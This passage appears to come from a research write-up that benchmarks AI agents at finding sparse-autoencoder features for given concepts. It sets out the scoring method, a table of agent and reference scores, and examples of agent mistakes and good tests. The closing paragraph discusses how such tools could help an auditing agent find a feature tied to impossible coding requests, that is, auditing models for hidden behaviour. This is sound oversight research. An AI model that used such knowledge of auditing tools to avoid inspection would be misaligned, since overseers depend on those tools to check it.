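- **Rank** compares how prominent the two features are on texts that express the concept. If r is the submitted feature's average position in the dictionary and r₀ the reference's, the score is 200 · r₀ / (r + r₀). A tie gives 100.
- **Activation** is 100 · (2 · AUROC − 1), where AUROC is the chance that the feature fires more on a text with the concept than on a control. The score is 100 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing.
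- **Steering** is how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when the feature is turned up, as a percentage of a four-point scale. The comparison is with no steering or a random direction, whichever does better.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
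| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents came close to the reference at separating the concept from controls but reached only about half its steering score. Tan and colleagues see this as a weakness in finding features with causal effects. It also results from the setup, because the agents could not steer before submitting and had to guess a feature's effect from what activates it, which is a poor guide.

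Claude Opus 5 chose the reference feature in 25 of its 60 searches, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24 of its 60. Both agents usually found the feature but had trouble choosing it from among the candidates. Opus tested it but chose another feature in 27 searches, saw it without testing it in 5, and never saw it in 3. Sonnet tested and rejected it in 9, saw it without testing it in 21, and never saw it in 6.

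Some of the agents' choices were plainly wrong. In two searches, the agent designed a good test but misread the result. Opus 5, looking for a Portuguese feature, wrote matched sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and steering with it produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2, looking for a clinical symptoms feature, submitted one that fired at 70.25 on a patient history containing no symptoms, and dismissed that result as negligible.

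Opus 5 did much better on the concept "cat". One candidate fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a pet. Opus then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and the feature fired on both, at 44.00 and 24.54, so it was responding to the letters. Opus rejected it and chose the reference feature, which barely reacted to either phrase. A one-shot labeler working from passages about pets would probably have labeled both features "cats".

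Other apparent mistakes look more like reasonable disagreements with the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol's choice for Portuguese got a rank score of 3.97 because its average position was about 643, while the reference's was 13. But it separated the evaluation texts perfectly and scored slightly higher than the reference on steering (88.8 versus 85.0). It is also arguably the better feature for Portuguese text. In Sol's own tests, the reference feature fired at 33.67 on an English passage about the Portuguese language but only 20.96 on a passage in Portuguese, while Sol's feature stayed at zero on the English passage.

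The same thing happened with real-estate listings. In nine searches, three agents never chose the reference, whose steering score was 39.4. Seven times they chose a feature that scored 90.0, although about a third of the text it produced was broken. Tan and colleagues also used the evaluation texts to select and check the reference features, which favors the references on rank and activation. The gap between agents and "experts" is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

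Testing more features didn't reliably improve the overall score. Kimi K3 scored highest and tested an average of 32 features per search, while Opus 5 tested 80 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came sixth, tested 67.

Labels would probably have added little to retrieval here, because an agent that knows the concept can write text expressing it and see which features activate. Opus and Sonnet found the reference feature this way in at least 90% of searches. An auditor doesn't know the concept in advance, so a list of labels can suggest subjects it wouldn't have thought to write about. With a tool like the one in SAEScientist-Bench, the AuditBench agent that saw the label about programming problems could have checked which coding requests activate the feature, and might then have noticed that impossible ones stand out.
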